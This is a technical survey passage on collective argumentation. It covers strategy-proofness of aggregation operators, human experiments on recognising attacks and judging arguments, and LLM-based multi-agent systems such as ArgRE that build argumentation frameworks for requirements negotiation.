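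Awad and colleagues prove that a profitable lie under the sceptical operator is always benevolent, meaning that it helps at least one other agent and harms none. The operator decides an argument only if every submitted labelling agrees on it. Any argument newly decided because of the lie therefore gets the label that the honest agents gave it. The liar may disagree with some of these labels, so the honest agents gain at least as much as she does.

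This could help the two business partners who want the same deal for different reasons, but only if exactly one of them submits the other's labelling. If both do, the group is undecided again. The partner who switches also has to defend b in public although she rejects it, which the operator was designed to prevent.

The result also depends on how much agents dislike contradiction. If a clash between *in* and *out* counts twice as much as one between a definite label and *undecided*, agent 1's lie doesn't help her, since two double clashes are as bad as four single ones. If d attacked another argument, e, which both agents would reject, the lie would help her again, giving a distance of 4 instead of 5. The sceptical operator is strategy-proof only for agents who never prefer a result that adds disagreement of either kind, even if it reduces the other kind.

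The credulous and super-credulous operators are never strategy-proof under these measures, and lies can harm others. Suppose that agent 1 accepts one side of the Nixon diamond and agent 2 is undecided. If both are honest, the group adopts agent 1's opinion. But if agent 2 pretends to accept the other side, the two reported opinions conflict and the group is undecided, as agent 2 wanted. The lie harms agent 1, even though agent 2 did not sincerely oppose agent 1's opinion.

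### Lying about votes and values

*Collective argumentation* reports a result by Rahwan and Tohmé that plurality voting on labels is strategy-proof when agents vote only on a core group of arguments, called the focal set. This holds for an agent who cares only whether each of these arguments gets the label she favours, because her vote on one argument cannot affect another, and voting for a different label cannot help the one she wants. The reasoning fails if she also has a second choice. For example, if the other agents cast four votes for *out* and four for *undecided*, an agent who favours *in* but prefers *undecided* to *out* does best to vote *undecided*.

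Plurality voting can produce labellings that violate the attacks, and repairing them gives agents new opportunities to lie. In the bailout example, the repaired majority rule approves the bailout. Leader 1, who opposes it only on legal grounds, can prevent this by also denying that the bank's survival is critical, since a two-to-one majority then rejects that condition.

There seems to be no published analysis of how agents could manipulate value rankings, but the diesel car debate contains an example. Under the Borda rule, expert 2 can get the ban she wants by swapping the last two values in her ranking. Because the swap does not affect her own view of the debate, her contributions would not reveal it.

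Rahwan and colleagues connect such problems to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and no voter can ever gain by lying, whatever the voters' preferences, the rule must be a dictatorship. This is why positive results in this field restrict what agents want or know.

### Choosing which perspectives count

An agent can also influence a debate by affecting which considerations the group applies, without hiding or misreporting anything. In *Choosing the Lens*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) give the example of an engineer who proposes a change to a software service. She cannot alter how the reviewers rank performance, reliability and cost, but she may be able to influence which reviewers take part.

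In their model, every argument belongs to a perspective. An attack succeeds if the attacker's perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. If it fails, the model reverses it, so the target defeats the attacker. Their worked example has four arguments, to which we can assign the engineer's three perspectives:

| Argument | Perspective | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| t, which the engineer wants accepted | Performance | nothing |
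| a | Performance | t, b |
| b | Reliability | t, a |
| d | Cost | b |

With all three perspectives active, no ranking puts t in a preferred extension. The attack from a on t always succeeds because both arguments belong to the same perspective. Only b could defeat a, but whenever b is strong enough to do so, it also defeats t.

Now suppose that cost ranks above reliability and reliability above performance, and that the engineer gets the performance reviewers excluded, even though her own argument belongs to the performance perspective. The attack from a on t fails and reverses, d defeats b, and the group accepts d and t, which is the outcome she wants.

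Sadowski and Chudziak prove that no ranking of values in ordinary value-based argumentation leads the group to reject both a and b, so an agent could not get this result by lying about values. The proof depends on the model reversing failed attacks. If the model deleted them instead, the group would accept a, d and t together, and a suitable value ranking could produce the same outcome.

Working out which perspectives to exclude can be hard. When some perspectives are mandatory, deciding whether any selection gets an argument into the grounded extension is NP-complete, although checking a single selection is quick. In the proof, choosing which perspectives to activate corresponds to choosing which variables in a logical formula are true. The difficulty does little to protect small groups, since three perspectives allow only eight selections. Sadowski and Chudziak leave open what happens when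 several agents compete to choose the perspectives.

### Approaches without a strategic analysis

Merging seems to have no strategic analysis yet. Rahwan and Larson note that the work on merging by Coste-Marquis and colleagues treats agents as cooperative and does not discuss hidden arguments. An agent can also gain by misreporting attacks. In the example used to compare merging with pooling, agent 1 holds a→b and b→c and accepts a and c, but the merged framework leads the group to accept b. If she reports c→b instead of b→c, majorities support c→b and b→a, and the group accepts a and c, which is her own verdict. The reported attacks still support that verdict.

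The methods that turn votes into strengths or representative viewpoints also seem to lack such an analysis. For example, suppose a group chooses one viewpoint by the sum of the scores. The Canadian voter who approves f2, p1 and p2 scores 1 for {f2, p1, p2, m1} and 2/3 for {p1, p2, p3, m1}. If she approves only f2, the second score falls to 0, so her ballot favours the first viewpoint by 1 instead of 1/3. This does not work under MaxCov, which counts only scores of 1.

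Debate protocols have received more attention, though agents in the simulations of voting strategies can choose when to vote but cannot lie about the attacks they hold. Maher's *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* studies disputes in which players may collude or spy on one another. Under the grounded semantics, such disputes resist both kinds of corruption, roughly meaning that it is computationally hard to work out how to exploit them. Under the stable semantics, they resist spying, but their resistance to collusion depends on what the players want.

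Arisaka and colleagues' model of a trial lets the parties choose which arguments to present. Agent defence, however, takes the record of who holds which argument as given, so in the dinner example Alice could get the argument for meat accepted under individual defence by claiming Bob's reply as her own.

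## Tests with people and with language-model agents

Even honest members can report only the attacks they notice and the verdicts they reach. Merging depends on people recognising attacks in much the same way, and pooling depends on their verdicts roughly matching those that some semantics yields for the attacks. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with students. In another experiment, participants said which group decisions they would endorse, and in some recent systems language models do the arguing.

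### Recognising attacks

In 2010, Rahwan and colleagues published the first experiment on how people evaluate Dung-style frameworks. Participants lost confidence in an argument when a second argument attacked it and regained confidence when a third attacked the second, as Dung's notion of defence predicts. The experiment assumed that participants would see the intended attacks. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested this assumption in two pilot studies, using the 2010 arguments and new ones. In one, 27 students saw two arguments at a time and either accepted each argument, rejected it or suspended judgment. The researchers inferred the direction of the attack from these responses. In the other, 14 specialists in formal argumentation judged every possible attack directly.

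| | Students | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments: judgments that matched the intended relation | 74% | 84% |
| 2010 arguments: judgments that matched the intended relation | 56% | 73% |
| 2010 arguments: one-way attacks recognised as one-way | 17% | 44% |

Most participants took the one-way attacks in the 2010 arguments for mutual ones. In those attacks, the attacker's conclusion contradicts a premise of its target, and nothing indicates which of the two is more credible. If one report claims that a shop is open and another that it is closed, each seems to count against the other. The difference matters because an unanswered one-way attack defeats its target, whereas a mutual attack may leave the conflict unresolved, as in the Nixon diamond. More than half of the trained specialists' judgments on these attacks also differed from what the designers intended.

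For the main study, Cramer and Guillaume chose the arguments with the highest agreement and recruited 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, give the full results for the same students. Each student received one set of arguments and drew an arrow for every attack she saw. Her group of three to five then discussed the drawings and settled on a common one, after which she drew a final version alone. The sets corresponded to three frameworks:

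- **Chain:** C attacks B, and B attacks A.
- **Floating conclusion:** C and D attack each other, both attack B, and B attacks A.
- **Cycle:** C attacks D, D attacks E and E attacks C. All three attack B, and B attacks A.

| Framework | Students | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 45 | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| Floating conclusion | 60 | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| Cycle | 25 | 77.4% | 88.1% |

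Discussion mainly helped the students find attacks they had missed. They drew 64% of the intended attacks before discussion and 80% after it. For pairs where the designers intended no attack, they correctly left out the arrow 80% of the time before discussion and 81% after it.

These figures are for single arrows, but a group that merges frameworks uses each member's whole framework. Four arguments form 12 ordered pairs. If a student judged each pair correctly 82.5% of the time and her errors were independent, she would draw the whole framework as intended about one time in ten. Errors probably cluster, so the true share of correct frameworks may be higher.

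A majority vote corrects many individual mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. Most of the 60 students who worked on the floating conclusion at first omitted the attack from C to D. A majority vote on their first drawings would therefore have kept only the attack from D to C, so that D defeats both C and B and the grounded extension is {A, D}. After discussion, 55% drew the missing attack, so a majority vote would have included it. C and D would then attack each other, and the grounded extension would be empty. When the vote is close, a few people's opinions about one attack can decide whether the group accepts two arguments or none.

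### Judging arguments

The students also accepted each argument, rejected it or suspended judgment, before and after another discussion. In the chain, most of them accepted A and C and rejected B, as every standard semantics requires. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren also found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the formal theory in most cases.

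Outside knowledge can override the attacks. In one version of the chain, A was a news report that Donald Trump had shot a lion. The only objection to the report had been defeated, but 40% of the students accepted it and 40% rejected it.

In the floating conclusion case, the grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided, while a reasoner who relies on what the preferred extensions share accepts A and rejects B. After discussion, the students' verdicts on A and B matched the prediction from the preferred extensions in 100% of cases for a scientific topic, 97.5% for a mathematical one and 67.5% for a news story. They matched the grounded semantics in 0%, 2.5% and 27.5% of cases, respectively.

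This counts against the operators of Caminada and Pigozzi, which suspend a floating conclusion even when every member accepts it. The 100% result for the scientific example is weaker evidence than it appears. Argument A relies on a 1972 encyclopedia to conclude that a specimen is an enzyme, B cites a 2006 article that denies it, and C and D are 2011 studies that correct the article. C concludes that the specimen is a biologically active enzyme, and D that it is an inactive one. Students could have accepted A because both studies call the specimen an enzyme, without considering how the attacks combine.

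In the cycle, neither the grounded nor the preferred semantics accepts or rejects anything. CF2, a semantics that Baroni, Giacomin and Guida proposed in 2005, does, because it does not require a set of arguments to defend its members. It divides the framework into components within which every argument can reach every other by following attacks. Starting with the components that nothing outside attacks, it chooses a conflict-free set to which no argument can be added without creating a conflict, deletes the arguments in later components that this set attacks, and continues with those components. Here it can choose C, D or E, and each choice deletes B, so CF2 always accepts A.

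Of the 50 final verdicts on A and B in the cycle, 28 matched CF2, six matched the other two semantics and 16 matched neither. Before discussion the numbers were 20, 11 and 19. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that some students dismissed A because it cited an encyclopedia from 1962, while the other sources were about 40 years newer. The results are also weaker evidence than 50 independent verdicts would be, because they come from five groups of five students who were told to reach a consensus if they could. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have conformed to the majority.

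Guillaume and colleagues found that CF2 predicted 72.4% of the students' final verdicts when applied to the framework the researchers had intended, but only 63.6% when applied to each student's own drawing. These students seem to have judged the arguments partly without consulting the attacks they had drawn, whereas the case for merging members' attacks instead of pooling their verdicts depends on the attacks being the reasons for the verdicts.

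### Larger frameworks and a simpler strategy

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) uses arguments about an invented island with buried treasure and some dishonest inhabitants, to keep participants from using outside knowledge. In one argument, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy and that there is a treasure in front of the well. This attacks the argument that relies on what Hans says. The 61 students each judged six of twelve frameworks, which had three to eight arguments, and saw a diagram of the attacks beside the text. They again discussed their answers in small groups before deciding alone.

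The table gives, for four of the semantics, the share of final answers that each predicted. Two relatives of CF2 scored below it in every column. "Consistent" students are the 49 who, in more than 80% of their answers, followed a few rules common to all the semantics, such as accepting an argument if they had rejected all its attackers.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 consistent students | 27 of these who departed from the grounded semantics |
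|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% |

The grounded semantics did much better here than in the earlier study, partly because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" every time would have matched it on 80% of the arguments. Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 of the consistent students found the task demanding and used a similar shortcut, suspending judgment whenever there was any reason for doubt. The last column leaves those students out, which was bound to lower the score of the grounded semantics. Their exclusion does not explain why CF2 also beat the preferred semantics among the remaining students.

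On one framework, which contains a cycle of six attacks, the students' answers agreed better with the preferred semantics than with CF2. In the cycle, each of the arguments a1 to a5 attacks the next, and a6 attacks a1. The preferred extensions of this cycle on its own are {a1, a3, a5} and {a2, a4, a6}. CF2 also allows {a1, a4}, since adding any other argument would create a conflict. This set omits a3 even though it does not contain a2, the only argument that attacks a3.

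Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, designed a variant called SCF2 that excludes sets like {a1, a4}. If an argument and its attackers are not in an odd-length cycle, any SCF2 extension that contains none of the attackers must contain the argument. SCF2 also follows the principle that deleting an argument that every extension attacks should not change the extensions, because nobody in a rational debate would bring that argument up. Cramer and van der Torre report that SCF2 explains the 2019 answers better than any earlier semantics. They used those answers to support their design, so a fair test needs new participants.

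The choice of semantics also affects the theorems about groups. In the example where all three agents accept C, majority voting on attacks produces an isolated cycle of three arguments, and C is no longer accepted. Under CF2, however, each argument in the cycle belongs to one of the three extensions, so C remains acceptable in the weak sense of belonging to some extension. Chen and Endriss's proof that only a dictatorship preserves a shared argument relies on such a cycle having no acceptable arguments, so it carries over to CF2 if acceptance means belonging to every extension, but not if belonging to some extension is enough.

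### Which group decisions people endorse

Individual reasoning is only part of the question, because a group also needs a rule that its members will accept. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* describes an online experiment with 400 US residents, run in 2015 by Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues. Each participant read six stories about a committee of ten. In one, the committee must decide whether the government should stock up on flu medicines:

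- A: an expert virologist calls the flu a threatening pandemic, so the government should stock up.
- B: journalists report that the expert has a financial interest in the manufacturers, so the committee cannot rely on her advice.
- C: the expert's employer denies this, so the committee can rely on it.

Six committee members accept C and reject B, and four do the opposite. The participants chose whether the committee should conclude that the government should stock up, or remain undecided and postpone the decision. Plurality voting leads to the first outcome. The operators of Caminada and Pigozzi lead to the second, because they never overrule a member.

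Overall, 64% of the responses favoured the plurality outcome. That outcome received significantly more than half of the responses in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions, and "undecided" did so in none. Participants were less willing to side with the majority when it was six to four than when it was nine to one. They were also less willing when the decision would harm an individual, such as a ban for a football player (59%, against 68% for other decisions). When the vote was close and someone would be harmed, they had no clear preference.

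Some participants also read that every member would have to defend the decision, or would share the blame if it proved wrong. Caminada and Pigozzi designed their operators for groups in this position, but neither statement had a detectable effect. Awad and colleagues suggest an explanation in which a member bears a burden d when she has to defend a decision she opposed, and a burden u when she has to defend indecision although she has an opinion. If m of the N members are in the minority, the group's total burden is md for a plurality decision and Nu for indecision, so the plurality decision has the smaller burden if u is greater than (m/N)d. This means u must exceed 40% of d when the vote is six to four, but only 10% when it is nine to one, which agrees with the effect of the margin.

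The participants saw the outcomes but not the rules that produced them, and they judged committees they did not belong to. A member who had to defend a decision against her own view might feel differently. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would rather vote on the conditions or on the conclusion, because both methods lead to the same result in the flu story, unlike in the bailout dilemma. Anyone in the flu story who rejects B has no remaining objection to A.

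### Letting language models build the framework

Groups of people seldom write down their attacks, and language models can now do it for them. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, use several agents to negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. Five agents, all run on the same model, each speak for one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethical and legal responsibility. The system builds its framework as follows:

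1. Each agent drafts requirements from the same project description.
2. Pairs of agents negotiate over conflicting drafts for up to three rounds. One proposes, the other objects, and the first revises.
3. A language model extracts the proposals, objections and revisions from the record as arguments.
4. Fixed rules add the attacks. An objection attacks the proposal it challenges, and a revision attacks both the proposal it replaces and the objection it answers.
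5. A language model looks for conflicts between separate negotiations, and the system adds an attack if the model's confidence reaches a threshold.
6. An ordinary program computes the grounded or a preferred extension, and the system keeps the proposals and revisions it contains.

In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent proposes that the car may take 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor data (a1). The efficiency agent objects that the limit must be 30 milliseconds (a2). The safety agent suggests a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slower one for anomalies (a3), the efficiency agent asks for further conditions (a4), and the safety agent adds them (a5). The efficiency agent then accepts (a6). The attacks are a2→a1, a3→a1, a3→a2, a4→a3, a5→a3, a5→a4 and a6→a2.

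Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so both are in the grounded extension. They defeat a2, a3 and a4. Since a2 and a3 are the only attackers of a1, the extension also contains a1, the original 500-millisecond proposal, which the agents had replaced. Cheng and colleagues treat a1 as a record of the original intention, and a later stage merges it into a5. In Dung's theory, defeating an attacker restores its target, but in a negotiation, replacing a revision with a better one does not revive the first draft. An extra attack from a5 to a1 would keep a1 out. Dropping the attack from a6 to a2, which none of the fixed rules produces, would also do this, but it would bring back the objection a2.

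Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Rashomon Memory*, apply a similar method to the memory of an AI assistant. Several instances of a language model interpret the same events from different perspectives and store their interpretations separately. In the paper's example, a company gave a client a 15% discount and must decide whether to offer the client's subsidiary similar terms. The relationship perspective records the discount as a way of building trust, the financial one as a loss of margin, and the risk one as a precedent. Each proposes an answer and may attack another's by claiming it would mislead the person asking. The system then computes the grounded extension. If one answer survives, the system presents it, and if several do, it combines them. If the perspectives all attack one another, it reports the disagreement.

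With three perspectives there are six possible attacks, and the response can depend on any of them:

| Attacks | Answers in the grounded extension | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Combine all three |
| Financial→relationship | Financial, risk | Combine two |
| Financial→relationship, relationship→financial | Risk | Present the risk answer |
| The same two, and financial→risk | None | Report a conflict |

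In the paper's account of the discount, the financial and relationship perspectives attack each other, as in the third row. If there are no other attacks, the risk answer wins only because nothing attacks it. The response would change if a language model produced one more or one fewer attack. Sadowski and Chudziak state that the computation is deterministic only once the graph is fixed, and they call the graph's reliability the central open problem.

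Numerical strengths make a decision less dependent on whether a single attack exists, but someone has to choose the numbers. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistive robot in a frailty assessment where a caregiver and a care recipient disagree. The users' preferences and reasons and the robot's own observations become arguments, each with a base score between 0 and 1. Let E be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, and let q = E²/(1 + E²). If the base score is t, the final strength is t + (1 − t)q when E is positive and t − tq otherwise.

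Suppose a care recipient's wish to pause has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6. Then E is 0.2 and the strength of the wish is 0.52. If the robot observes that she is exhausted and adds this as a supporter of strength 0.9, E rises to 1.1 and the strength to 0.77. The robot recalculates the strengths as the situation changes, so it can reverse a decision during the task. Civit and colleagues vary the base scores to see how the outcome changes. This does not test whether both users would consider the outcome fair, which depends heavily on who sets the scores.

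### Where the gains come from

Cheng and colleagues also ran ArgRE without its formal semantics, which partly shows what the semantics contributes. In that version, the agents negotiate in the same way, but a heuristic that weighs their priorities combines the results. The comparison includes two other multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev. The table gives averages over five projects with three runs each. The first row measures how similar the final requirements are to the first drafts, and the second gives the share of relevant regulatory clauses that the requirements satisfy.

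| | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without argumentation | ArgRE, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to first drafts | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Regulatory clauses covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Verifiability (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.96 | 4.96 | 4.70 |
| Feasibility (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 | 4.60 |

ArgRE beats the other two systems on every row even without argumentation, so its advantage comes from the rest of the design. Adding argumentation lowers three of the four scores, but none of the differences is statistically significant with 15 pairs of runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to a stricter standard. For example, the system loses a clause if a later revision defeats the only draft that satisfies it. For the self-driving car, 12 of the 17 requirements that the raters saw from the heuristic version were missing from the argumentation version. Some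 of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

The gain was in how well the system explained its results. Three independent raters scored the justifications for 21 requirements that both versions had accepted, and the average was 4.32 out of 5 with argumentation and 3.07 without. But the raters saw the graph and a step-by-step trace for the version with argumentation and only the list of requirements for the other, so any written explanation might have raised the score. The raters also agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average, the system could reconstruct a complete trace for only 41% of the accepted requirements.

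The choice of semantics had no effect in the main experiment, because the pairwise negotiations produced graphs without cycles. All the attacks came from the fixed rules, because none of the conflicts that the language model found between negotiations reached the confidence threshold of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the model added 18 attacks in the car project and nine in a bookkeeping project, and these attacks created cycles. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether they improved the requirements.

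In a separate experiment, agents from different negotiations could criticise each other's accepted proposals, which also creates cycles. The grounded extension then covered 78.3% of the clauses, while a preferred extension chosen by the agents' priorities covered 86.2%. Here, coverage did depend on the semantics, as well as on the weights that someone had assigned to each concern.

Argumentation raised the average running time from 55 to 140 seconds. Most of the increase came from the language-model calls that extract arguments and attacks, while computing the extension took less than a second. All the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a current model would extract arguments and attacks.

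ArgRE's evaluation does not compare it with a majority vote among the agents, a free-form debate or a single model working alone. Free-form debate would be a natural comparison because its agents also criticise one another, though they do so without a graph and revise their answers over several rounds until they converge. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier work found that structured disagreement between language models gives better results than one model criticising itself. The version of ArgRE without argumentation already has that benefit.

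A fair comparison would give every method the same number of model calls, since a single model may also improve when given several attempts. It would also include a version that keeps the extracted arguments but assigns the attacks at random. If that version did as well as the original, the improvement would come from the extra calls and the extraction, not from the attacks or the semantics applied to them.
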